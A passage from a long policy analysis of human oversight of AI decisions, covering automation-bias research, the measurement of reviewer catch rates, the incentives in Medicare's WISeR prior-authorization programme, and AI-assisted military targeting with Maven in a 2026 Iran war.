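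Training in AI doesn't solve the problem. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors who used ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the results. All 44 doctors had taken a course on AI and could ignore the chatbot. Half received sound advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 85% on average and the second scored 73%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each.

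AI advice can greatly improve or worsen diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recounts a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health workers in which correct AI support made a right decision far more likely, while wrong support made participants less accurate than they were without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a chatbot's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Junior staff thus seem to be the most affected by the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Hospitals may pair the tool with junior staff to save money, which would leave few people able to notice its errors.

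### Reviewers who help, and reviewers who refuse good advice

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports the most encouraging trial, in which general cardiologists assessed patients with or without help from a chat model called AMIE. The assessments they wrote with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up information in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention. They called many of these cases mild, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. The 6.5% leaves out any cases they failed to notice, so the comparison of errors is better evidence.

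These were specialists working on cases in their own field, with time to ask questions. Such conditions are close to the best case for human review, and few agencies offer them to their reviewers.

Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Doctors with a chatbot scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected its answers, and others may not have asked it the right questions. Either way, the doctors gained little of the benefit the chatbot could have provided. The *Vincennes* crew made the same sort of mistake, with far deadlier results, when they misread the airliner.

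The earlier formula for wrong decisions needs another term to account for this. If *f* is the share of the tool's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse, then:

Wrong decisions that take effect = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases. Reviewers who catch 60% of its errors will still add more errors than they remove if they reverse more than about 3.2% of its correct outputs. For reviewers who catch 20%, the limit is about 1.1%. The limits are low because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones, so reversing even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of review.

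### Aircraft, teachers and selective trust

Most experiments on automation bias have been small and have not been about war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and said whether it was friendly or hostile. Usually they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some heard that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others heard that testing was still under way. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

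People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers on the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. If the same pattern holds for staff, a short introductory course could make them trust a tool more than they should. However, the survey compared different people and did not test anyone before and after a course.

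Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The survey is therefore a better measure of willingness to follow advice than of bias.

Kahn and her co-authors then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well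 tested, which is a sensible response.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but they did not assign it at random. The cadets were all at an American academy in 2025, while the civilians lived in nine countries and answered in 2022. No lives depended on the answers, and a lieutenant under fire may behave quite differently.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people distrust good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. Both the figure and the conclusion are doubtful, because the paper counts about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having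 rejected good advice.

Reviewers may also trust a tool selectively. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call for more research on such biases in government. They have also run three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

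Those participants were ordinary citizens. The 1,345 civil servants in a third experiment did not show the same selective trust. Shortly before that experiment, a national scandal had broken out over Dutch authorities who, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The results are mixed, but selective trust is serious enough to check for. An overall catch rate of 60% could be 65% for most people and 30% for a minority whom reviewers readily think badly of.

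### What the Patriot incidents show about monitoring

In all these experiments, people had to approve or change an answer before it took effect. When a reviewer only monitors a tool, an error takes effect if the reviewer is slow or unsure.

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that human approval and human monitoring can both fail. In the first case, the system wrongly classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew chose to fire on the basis of that classification. The shootdown of an American F/A-18 was closer to a failure of monitoring. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers made ready against what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode and fired without a further order. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier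 by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

A hypothetical example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to judge each alarm, reaches a judgement in time for 40% of false alarms, and is right in 80% of those cases. Under monitoring, where the system fires unless the operator stops it, the operator prevents 32% of wrongful launches. Under approval, where the system fires only if the operator agrees, it also holds fire in the 60% of cases where the operator runs out of time, which raises the share prevented to 92%.

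Requiring approval would also block most launches against real missiles, and a missile that gets through could sink a ship. When the target is a building, a missed response only delays the strike. The argument for monitoring therefore depends on how much damage a delay would do, and has little to do with whether the machine is clever. The 92% is also based on the assumption that a hurried operator does nothing. If people under pressure tend to press "approve", as they might when they think a missile is coming at them, the advantage shrinks quickly.

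### How a heavier caseload lowers the catch rate

Adding cases can ruin a review procedure that used to work. In a hypothetical example, an agency has ten reviewers, each with 480 minutes a day, and a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Arrangement | Minutes per reviewed case | Errors by the tool | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, all reviewed | 4.8 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
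| 5,000 cases, all reviewed | 0.96 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 200 |
| 5,000 cases, only the riskiest 1,000 reviewed | 4.8 | 250 | 75 (30%) | 175 |

The caseload grows fivefold and the harm tenfold. If the reviewers had kept catching 60% of errors, 100 errors would have taken effect instead of 200, so half of the harm comes from rushed review. A manager who looked only at cases closed per day would think the staff had become five times as productive. Keeping 4.8 minutes per case would take 50 reviewers, and their salaries might use up whatever the tool saves.

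The last row assumes that the riskiest fifth of cases contains half of the errors. Reviewing only those cases catches more errors than skimming every case, as long as they contain more than a third of the errors. But the other 4,000 cases are then automated decisions, and the agency should label them that way and apply any rules it has for automated decisions.

A better protection is to limit the number of cases per reviewer, based on the measured share of errors that reviewers catch. The agency also has to decide in advance what happens to cases above the limit, because otherwise someone will raise it as soon as the workload increases. A health payer could approve treatments that nobody has had time to review, and a military headquarters could decide not to attack unreviewed targets. The same calculation applies to the clinicians who review proposed refusals under WISeR and to the officers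 who rely on Maven's proposals.

### Ways to arrange the review

Asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the tool's output is probably the most promising change. Green is pessimistic about most remedies but cites two studies in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used algorithms. The experiments above fit this pattern. The radiologists, who saw the suggestion before rating an image, did very badly when it was wrong. The aircraft spotters, who had to give their own answer first, switched to the AI's wrong answer much less often. However, the tasks and people differed so much that this comparison is only weak evidence.

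The tool then saves no time, because the reviewer does the whole job again, but it can still improve accuracy if disagreements go to a second person. In the invented health agency, staff were wrong in 6% of cases and the tool in 9%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 139 of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and both be wrong on only about 5. A second reviewer who settled four-fifths of the disagreements correctly would bring total errors to about 33, compared with 60 for a person working alone. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because staff and the tool tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

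A second reviewer helps most when they have not seen the first reviewer's conclusion. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they missed errors independently. If the first reviewer's approval reassures the second, the pair may do hardly better than 60%. A second reviewer who sees only the cases where the tool and the first reviewer disagree will never find an error that both made, so the second reviewer should also see a random sample of the cases where they agree.

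The information shown with a recommendation also affects the catch rate, but research conflicts on whether explanations help. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats and found that doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed radiology cases more accurately than doctors who saw only its conclusion or had no help. Both findings can hold because, if a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more will raise average accuracy while lowering the catch rate.

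Giving reviewers evidence they can check themselves is safer than giving them an explanation. People defer to a tool more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. When a tool recommends refusing a treatment, this means putting the relevant page of the patient's record beside the recommendation. When it proposes a target, this means showing the date and source of each report, so that an officer can see at once if the newest picture of the building is eight years old. A confident paragraph on why the building is probably a barracks would be much less useful.

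Reviewers also need to be able to override a tool without being punished for it. The EDPS, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that staff may follow a tool because they fear the consequences if they override it and it turns out to be right. Some agencies unintentionally add to this fear. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides. That may discourage careless overrides, but it makes agreeing with the tool the quickest way to finish a case. An agency could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the tool.

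Reviewers should also have the power to stop a batch. Three wrong refusals from the same hospital in one morning probably have a common cause, and correcting only those three would leave the other wrong refusals to colleagues who may not notice them.

None of these arrangements helps with cases that never reach a reviewer. VA clinicians reading the list of patients flagged for suicide risk will not find the people the model missed, however carefully they read. Catching those errors requires someone to review a sample of the cases the tool did not flag.

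### Measuring the catch rate

Agencies often report the rate at which reviewers override the tool, because the computer records it automatically. Some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that the review is a formality. The rate means little on its own, as an invented example of four offices with 1,000 cases each shows.

| Office | Errors by the tool | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs reversed | Errors that take effect |
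|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 82 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but reviewers in A prevent most of the harm, while those in B make outcomes worse than they would be with no review. Offices C and D both override 0.5% of cases, but reviewers in C miss nearly all the errors and those in D miss none. A target for overrides would be worse than useless, since staff could meet it by reversing cases at random.

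An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by taking closed cases whose true answer it knows, attaching a wrong recommendation and putting them in the ordinary queue. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. A second system has to stop every planted case before it takes effect. In defence, the test belongs in an exercise, because nobody should put a false target into a live queue.

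The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. An obvious error, such as a recommendation to amputate a healthy leg, would not show whether reviewers can catch less obvious ones. Realistic examples can come from old complaints, successful appeals and errors found during silent running, when the tool's output is recorded but not used. For targeting, an exercise could include buildings that have changed use since the last image and civilian sites next to military ones.

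Planted cases must also be rare, because people catch a smaller share of errors when there are few of them. A catch rate measured when a third of the cases are wrong will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch when the tool is wrong 2% of the time. If one case in 200 is planted, an office that reviews 1,000 cases a day would collect 100 planted cases in a month. That is enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20%, but not a small decline. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be between about 46% and 72%.

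The agency should count only reviewers' final answers, not whether they changed their minds, to avoid the ambiguity in the West Point figures. The test should also include cases where the tool is known to be right, to show how often reviewers reverse good outputs. It also helps to have some reviewers decide the same cases without the tool. The cases are hard if these reviewers do as badly as those given wrong advice, but if they do better, the tool is misleading the reviewers who use it.

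An agency can compare review designs in the same way. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, to test whether a nudge could make them scrutinise its advice more. An agency with a few dozen reviewers could run a comparable trial in a week, with half of them judging each case before seeing the tool's output. It should repeat the measurement when the caseload rises or the supplier updates the tool, and break the results down by hour of the shift, because reviewers may catch far fewer errors late in the day.

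## Contracting out decisions and paying for them

Even a well-designed review may protect patients poorly if the reviewers' employer earns money only when they refuse requests. The clinicians who work on WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) are in this position. Since January 2026, six companies using AI have reviewed requests for selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington on behalf of Medicare, which insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays these companies a share of what their refusals save.

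Many people have private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, which routinely require prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had required it for only a few services. WISeR introduced both a requirement that most patients in traditional Medicare had never faced and, at the same time, a new way of paying the people who enforce it.

### One request, step by step

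Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient an epidural steroid injection for back pain, one of the 13 services that WISeR covers. The doctor sends a request and the medical records to Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes ordinary Medicare claims. If the request lacks essential information, such as a valid Medicare number, Innovaccer dismisses it without considering the medical question.

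Otherwise the company checks the records against Medicare's published coverage rules, which WISeR does not change. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software may approve a request without a person, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Placing the human check on refusals is right for patients, because a wrong approval mostly costs Medicare money. However, the clinician usually knows that the software did not approve the request, and this kind of cue misled doctors in the experiments on automation bias.

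CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) normally gives the company three days to decide on a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. A refusal letter must give detailed reasons, and the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a specialist.

An appeal is possible only after the doctor has warned the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, given the injection, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Somebody therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before anyone outside the company reconsiders the refusal. Some clinics might take that risk for an injection, but few would for an implanted nerve stimulator.

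The doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient straight away. The regional contractor then holds the claim while Innovaccer decides whether Medicare should pay. The clinic has 45 days to send the records Innovaccer asks for. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, argues that this leaves doctors with little choice, since the same company can refuse the claim after the treatment. That is fair for expensive treatments, but the option does let patients get cheap ones without waiting.

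Doctors who make at least 10 requests and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption of at least a year. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026.

### What prior authorization can save

CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of American healthcare spending. That figure covers far more than unnecessary treatment. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, well under 1% of the roughly $1 trillion that Medicare as a whole spends in a year.

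Refusing some treatments can also protect patients, because an unnecessary operation can injure them. CMS chose mostly non-emergency services that already had public coverage rules, and it has some evidence that prior authorization works. When it required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. After CMS began requiring approval for a group of hospital procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, spending on them dropped by almost a third, from $51 million in July to December 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023.

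Neither programme paid reviewers a share of savings, so this evidence supports prior authorization much better than it supports WISeR. CMS itself called the evidence for using AI in this work "nascent". One of its examples was a Massachusetts insurer that could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures immediately, which measures speed, not accuracy.

Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors apply to severe or chronic wounds, rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. These products made up 83% of spending on the services that WISeR covers. Federal inspectors had raised concerns about unusual billing and fraud.

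Prior authorization can stop a doctor from using a skin substitute on someone who doesn't need it, but it cannot lower the price. The average price per service rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. At 2019 prices, the 2024 volume would have cost about $1.1 billion, so most of the increase in spending came from higher prices. From January 2026, CMS separately cut its payment for most of these products nationwide to about $127 per square centimetre, from an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%, or about $9 billion on the 2024 figures.

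Spending on all the other WISeR services was about $2 billion nationwide in 2024 and had barely grown. About a fifth of the people who used WISeR services lived in the six states, so those states may account for roughly $400 million of it. If the companies refused a fifth of that, they would prevent $80 million of spending a year and could keep up to $20 million. Medicare would save less than the remainder, because some patients would get other treatments instead. KFF also expects the effect in the first year to be modest.

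WISeR also mostly affects patients whose care did not drive the surge in spending. In 2024, 86% of people who used these services were treated for orthopaedic pain, and only 9% received skin substitutes. CMS may add services and states later, which could increase the savings. But the price cut was the better tool for the problem that attracted the most attention, and it required no judgement about individual patients.

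### The first year

CMS published its request for applications in June 2025, took applications until 25 July and started the programme on 1 January 2026. The companies had a little over five months to prepare, and at least one had less. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS.

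| Company and state | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions | No written reply in the release |
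| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed its opening date and then an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

The letters show that CMS noticed problems within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. They do not establish that any patient lost necessary care, and they cover only the first three months. Patients in Texas and Oklahoma may also have had trouble, even though there was no letter to the companies there. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received quarterly spinal injections for years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection.

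In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. Hanson reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures the hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. This is the most detailed public account of the effect on patients, but the survey did not measure their health outcomes. Hospitals also have a reason to stress the delays, because they lose money and staff time to prior authorization. The survey covers only one state, whose contractor was among the four that CMS had warned.

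In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The other 38% could include requests for treatment that patients did not need, requests for treatment they did need, and requests with a missing page, so the approval rate does not measure how well the company is doing its job. It would be more useful to know how many of the refused requests the company approved after a doctor resubmitted them with no new medical evidence.

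In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for EFF, Cohen (2026) goes further than the letters, saying that about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints show "widespread delays and denials of care" and contain reports of patient harm. Complaints are good evidence that a problem exists but not of how common it is, because patients who got a quick approval had no reason to write. CMS could settle much of that question by publishing data on decision times, resubmissions and audits. Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reported that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June.

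### Who makes the decision

In May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that CMS's launch document for WISeR in effect gives the companies the power to decide whether Medicare pays some claims. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress for review before it took effect.

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. That can be true even if the companies make the decisions, since the clinicians work for them. CMS still writes the coverage rules, but under WISeR the person who decides whether a particular patient's records satisfy them is not a government employee. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors are private too, but the government pays them for the cost of their reviews, so unlike the WISeR companies, they do not earn more by refusing.

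Opponents in Congress have tried to end the programme by repealing it and by cutting off its funding. Senator Ron Wyden's repeal resolution failed in July, when senators split by party and refused by 50 votes to 46 to take it up. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on WISeR spending in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the spending law of February 2026. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the committee tried again in June. The June bill also stalled.

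Instead, Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. President Trump signed it on 2 September, and it funds the government until 11 December (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a year-end package combining another stopgap with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The hardest dispute was over money for the war with Iran. Another stopgap on the same terms would again leave WISeR in place, and Democrats could then bring back the ban once they take control of both chambers on 3 January.

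### What the payment rule rewards

When a company refuses a request and the refusal stands, CMS calculates its pay as follows:

Payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is what Medicare typically spent in that area over the previous 12 months when a patient received the service. The *discount* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps the company from getting credit for the contractors' work. The *quality multiplier* lowers the pay of companies that do badly on accuracy and speed. EFF put the companies' share at up to 20% when it sued in March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS had amended the payment terms in December 2025, which may explain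 the difference.

In an invented example with a lower share, a right of appeal does little to weaken this incentive. A contractor that keeps 10% of a $1,500 claim earns $150 by refusing it and nothing by approving it. Suppose the refusal is wrong, doctors appeal 10% of wrong refusals, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The agency then takes back the payment in 8% of cases, so the contractor can still expect $138. At WISeR's 25%, before the discount and quality multiplier, the contractor would earn $375 for the refusal and could expect $345 after appeals.

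WISeR has a stronger protection than appeals, because the company also loses its payment if it approves a resubmitted request. Whether the company keeps that payment after a wrong refusal depends on what the doctor does next.

| What the doctor does | Does the company keep the payment? | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmits within 120 days and gets approval | No | Treatment comes late |
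| Submits again after 120 days and gets approval | Yes | Treatment comes very late |
| Treats the patient, bills Medicare and wins the appeal | No | Treatment may come on time, but someone risks paying for it |
| Gives up | Yes | No treatment, or a different one |

If half of wrong refusals end in the first row and the other half face the same odds of appeal as before, the expected payment falls from $345 to about $173, but the company still earns more from a wrong refusal than from a right approval. In the second row, the company earns a share of savings that Medicare never made. The 120 days run from the date of the decision rather than the letter, so a company that sends its letters late shortens the time in which a doctor can cancel its payment.

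The incentive is greatest for expensive treatments. KFF found that Medicare spent an average of $17,200 per stimulator service in 2024. A quarter of that is $4,300, far more than a clinician's review is likely to cost. For a cheap injection, the expected payment may barely cover the cost of handling the request again.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* makes the best case for the agency's safeguards. The company gets one payment per patient and service, however many times it refuses, and must pay for every repeat review. CMS audits the company's decisions, pays it less if they are inaccurate and can end its contract. The threat of losing the contract could easily matter more than the payment rule, since the programme runs until 2031.

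All of this depends on the audits finding wrong refusals and on how much the company's pay is then cut. Suppose a company earns $375 each for rightly refusing 1,000 requests and an average of $172.50 each for wrongly refusing 200 more. The wrong refusals add $34,500 to the $375,000 it earns from the right ones. The quality multiplier would have to cut its total pay by more than about 8% to make the wrong refusals unprofitable.

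A share of savings gives a company more reason to look hard for waste than a fixed fee does, and CMS pays nothing if the company finds none. But the formula counts a refusal as a saving without subtracting the cost of the care the patient receives instead. If a patient who is refused an injection has an operation, Medicare may spend more while the company still gets its share. CMS planned to monitor increases in surgery and pain medication, which would help it notice this problem but would not correct the payment for a particular case.

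A similar dispute arose earlier over private Medicare plans. In 2023 the estates of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimate to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replies that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. KFF notes that Congress has investigated several large insurers over such tools.

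According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The win rate probably overstates the error rate, since patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. The low appeal rate matters more for contract design, because at these rates a company with a $375 payment at stake could expect to keep about $374 of it if appeals were the only check.

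### Terms for a better contract

The simplest change would be to pay the same for an approval as for a refusal. An agency could pay a fixed fee for each decision made on time and deduct money for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Without a deduction for wrong approvals, a company could earn the fee by approving everything. If the agency still wants to reward finding waste, it could add a bonus for refusals that its own auditors have confirmed, and pay it only once it knows which other treatments the patients received.

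The deductions require the agency to draw a random sample of decisions for audit. The sample must include uncontested refusals, because those are the ones that earn money under WISeR and no appeal will expose errors in them. It should also include requests that the software approved without human review. If auditors examine 400 refusals and find that 10% were wrong, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to set a company's pay.

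If the agency penalises only the errors in its audit sample, each penalty has to be large. Suppose it audits 4% of refusals and the company gains $345 from each wrong one. The penalty for each error must then exceed about $8,600 to remove the incentive, even if auditors recognise every error they examine. The agency could instead estimate the total number of wrong refusals from the sample and deduct a smaller amount for each, which is fairer and probably easier to enforce.

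Auditors also need to know how the company reached each decision. EFF says little is known about how the WISeR algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. The contract should give the agency the tool's decision rules, its test results and a log of every case. The log would record the software's version, the records it used, its recommendation, the clinician's decision and how long the clinician had the case open. The agency could use the log to see whether clinicians ever disagree with the software and to find every patient affected by a faulty update.

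Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or teach dishonest clinics how to get past the software. Both are legitimate reasons to keep some details from the public, but not from the agency paying for the decisions. The agency can publish error rates and decision times without publishing the code.

When a contractor misses a deadline, the contract needs to help the patient as well as penalise the company. CMS threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer, but withholding money does not get patients their injections. The contract could treat a request as approved if the company hasn't answered within, say, six days, and charge the company for any such treatment that auditors later find Medicare should not have covered. Clinics under investigation for fraud would need to be excluded from automatic approval, since they could otherwise profit by flooding a slow contractor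 with requests.

The programme should also have started smaller. CMS planned to add services over time and postponed two of the original ones, but it launched the programme in six states with six companies. It could have begun with one service in one state and run the software alongside the ordinary claims contractor for a few months, without putting the software's decisions into effect. Staff would have discovered a missing portal or unsent letters before any patient had to wait for them. The contract could then allow each expansion only if the company met set targets, such as answering 95% of requests on time and getting fewer than 3% of audited refusals wrong.

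An agency can get these terms much more easily before signing than afterwards, when it depends on a single company in each state. A 2026 GAO report reviewed 13 federal AI acquisitions and urged agencies to collect lessons from such purchases and apply them to later ones. Medicare's experience would be useful even to the Pentagon, which needs comparable logs from Palantir, the company behind Maven, to find out why the software proposed a particular target.

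## Setting the pace of AI-assisted targeting

Before the American attack on Iran in February 2026, military staff used software to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a school in Minab. A commander who shortens this preparation also leaves less time for somebody to notice that a target is a school.

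### The targeting cycle and Maven

The *targeting cycle* is the military sequence of finding, verifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. For a moving missile launcher, the cycle may take minutes. For a fixed site such as a headquarters, analysts build a file over months or years, and planners choose from lists of such files when a war begins. Minab was a fixed site. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) asked about the "preselected lists" that included it.

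American forces run much of this cycle on Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The most useful public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

| Step | What people do | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|
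| Find | Analysts look for possible targets | Puts many data sources on one map, and image models draw boxes around likely targets |
| Verify | Analysts establish what the object or site is now, and whether the law protects it | Displays the stored intelligence and lets analysts accept or correct the image models' labels |
| Approve | Lawyers advise and a commander decides | Keeps the target lists and attack plans, and can propose courses of action |
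| Strike | Staff choose a weapon and give the order | Ranks available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel, and transmits the order |
| Assess | Analysts work out what the strike hit | Displays live images of the effects |

Combining the data is probably the most valuable of these functions. Analysts used to collect information from separate systems, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, says they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

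The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated Maven's image detection, weapon matching and strike orders. Less is known about its language models. Palantir's documents describe assistants that answer questions about files a user uploads, and a former technology chief of the project says that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections. A 2023 Palantir video of an assistant proposing courses of action showed features that were still planned. News reports say that forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the Iran war, before the company's dispute with the Pentagon had ended. It is not publicly known whether any language model handled the Minab file.

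Nearly all the published claims about Maven's performance concern speed. One unnamed official said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates to support this.

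Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the same army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's image recognition did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since then. But buildings are harder to identify than tanks, because a barracks and a school can have the same shape and analysts have to work out how people use the building.

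### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but does not explain the comparison. AP reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, found that the attackers hit more sites in the opening days than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

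Staff had prepared the target lists beforehand, so reviewers did not have to judge a new target every 86 seconds. The pressure on reviewers came in the last days of February, when the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming air assault cut the time for finalising targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressing junior officers to supply targets faster.

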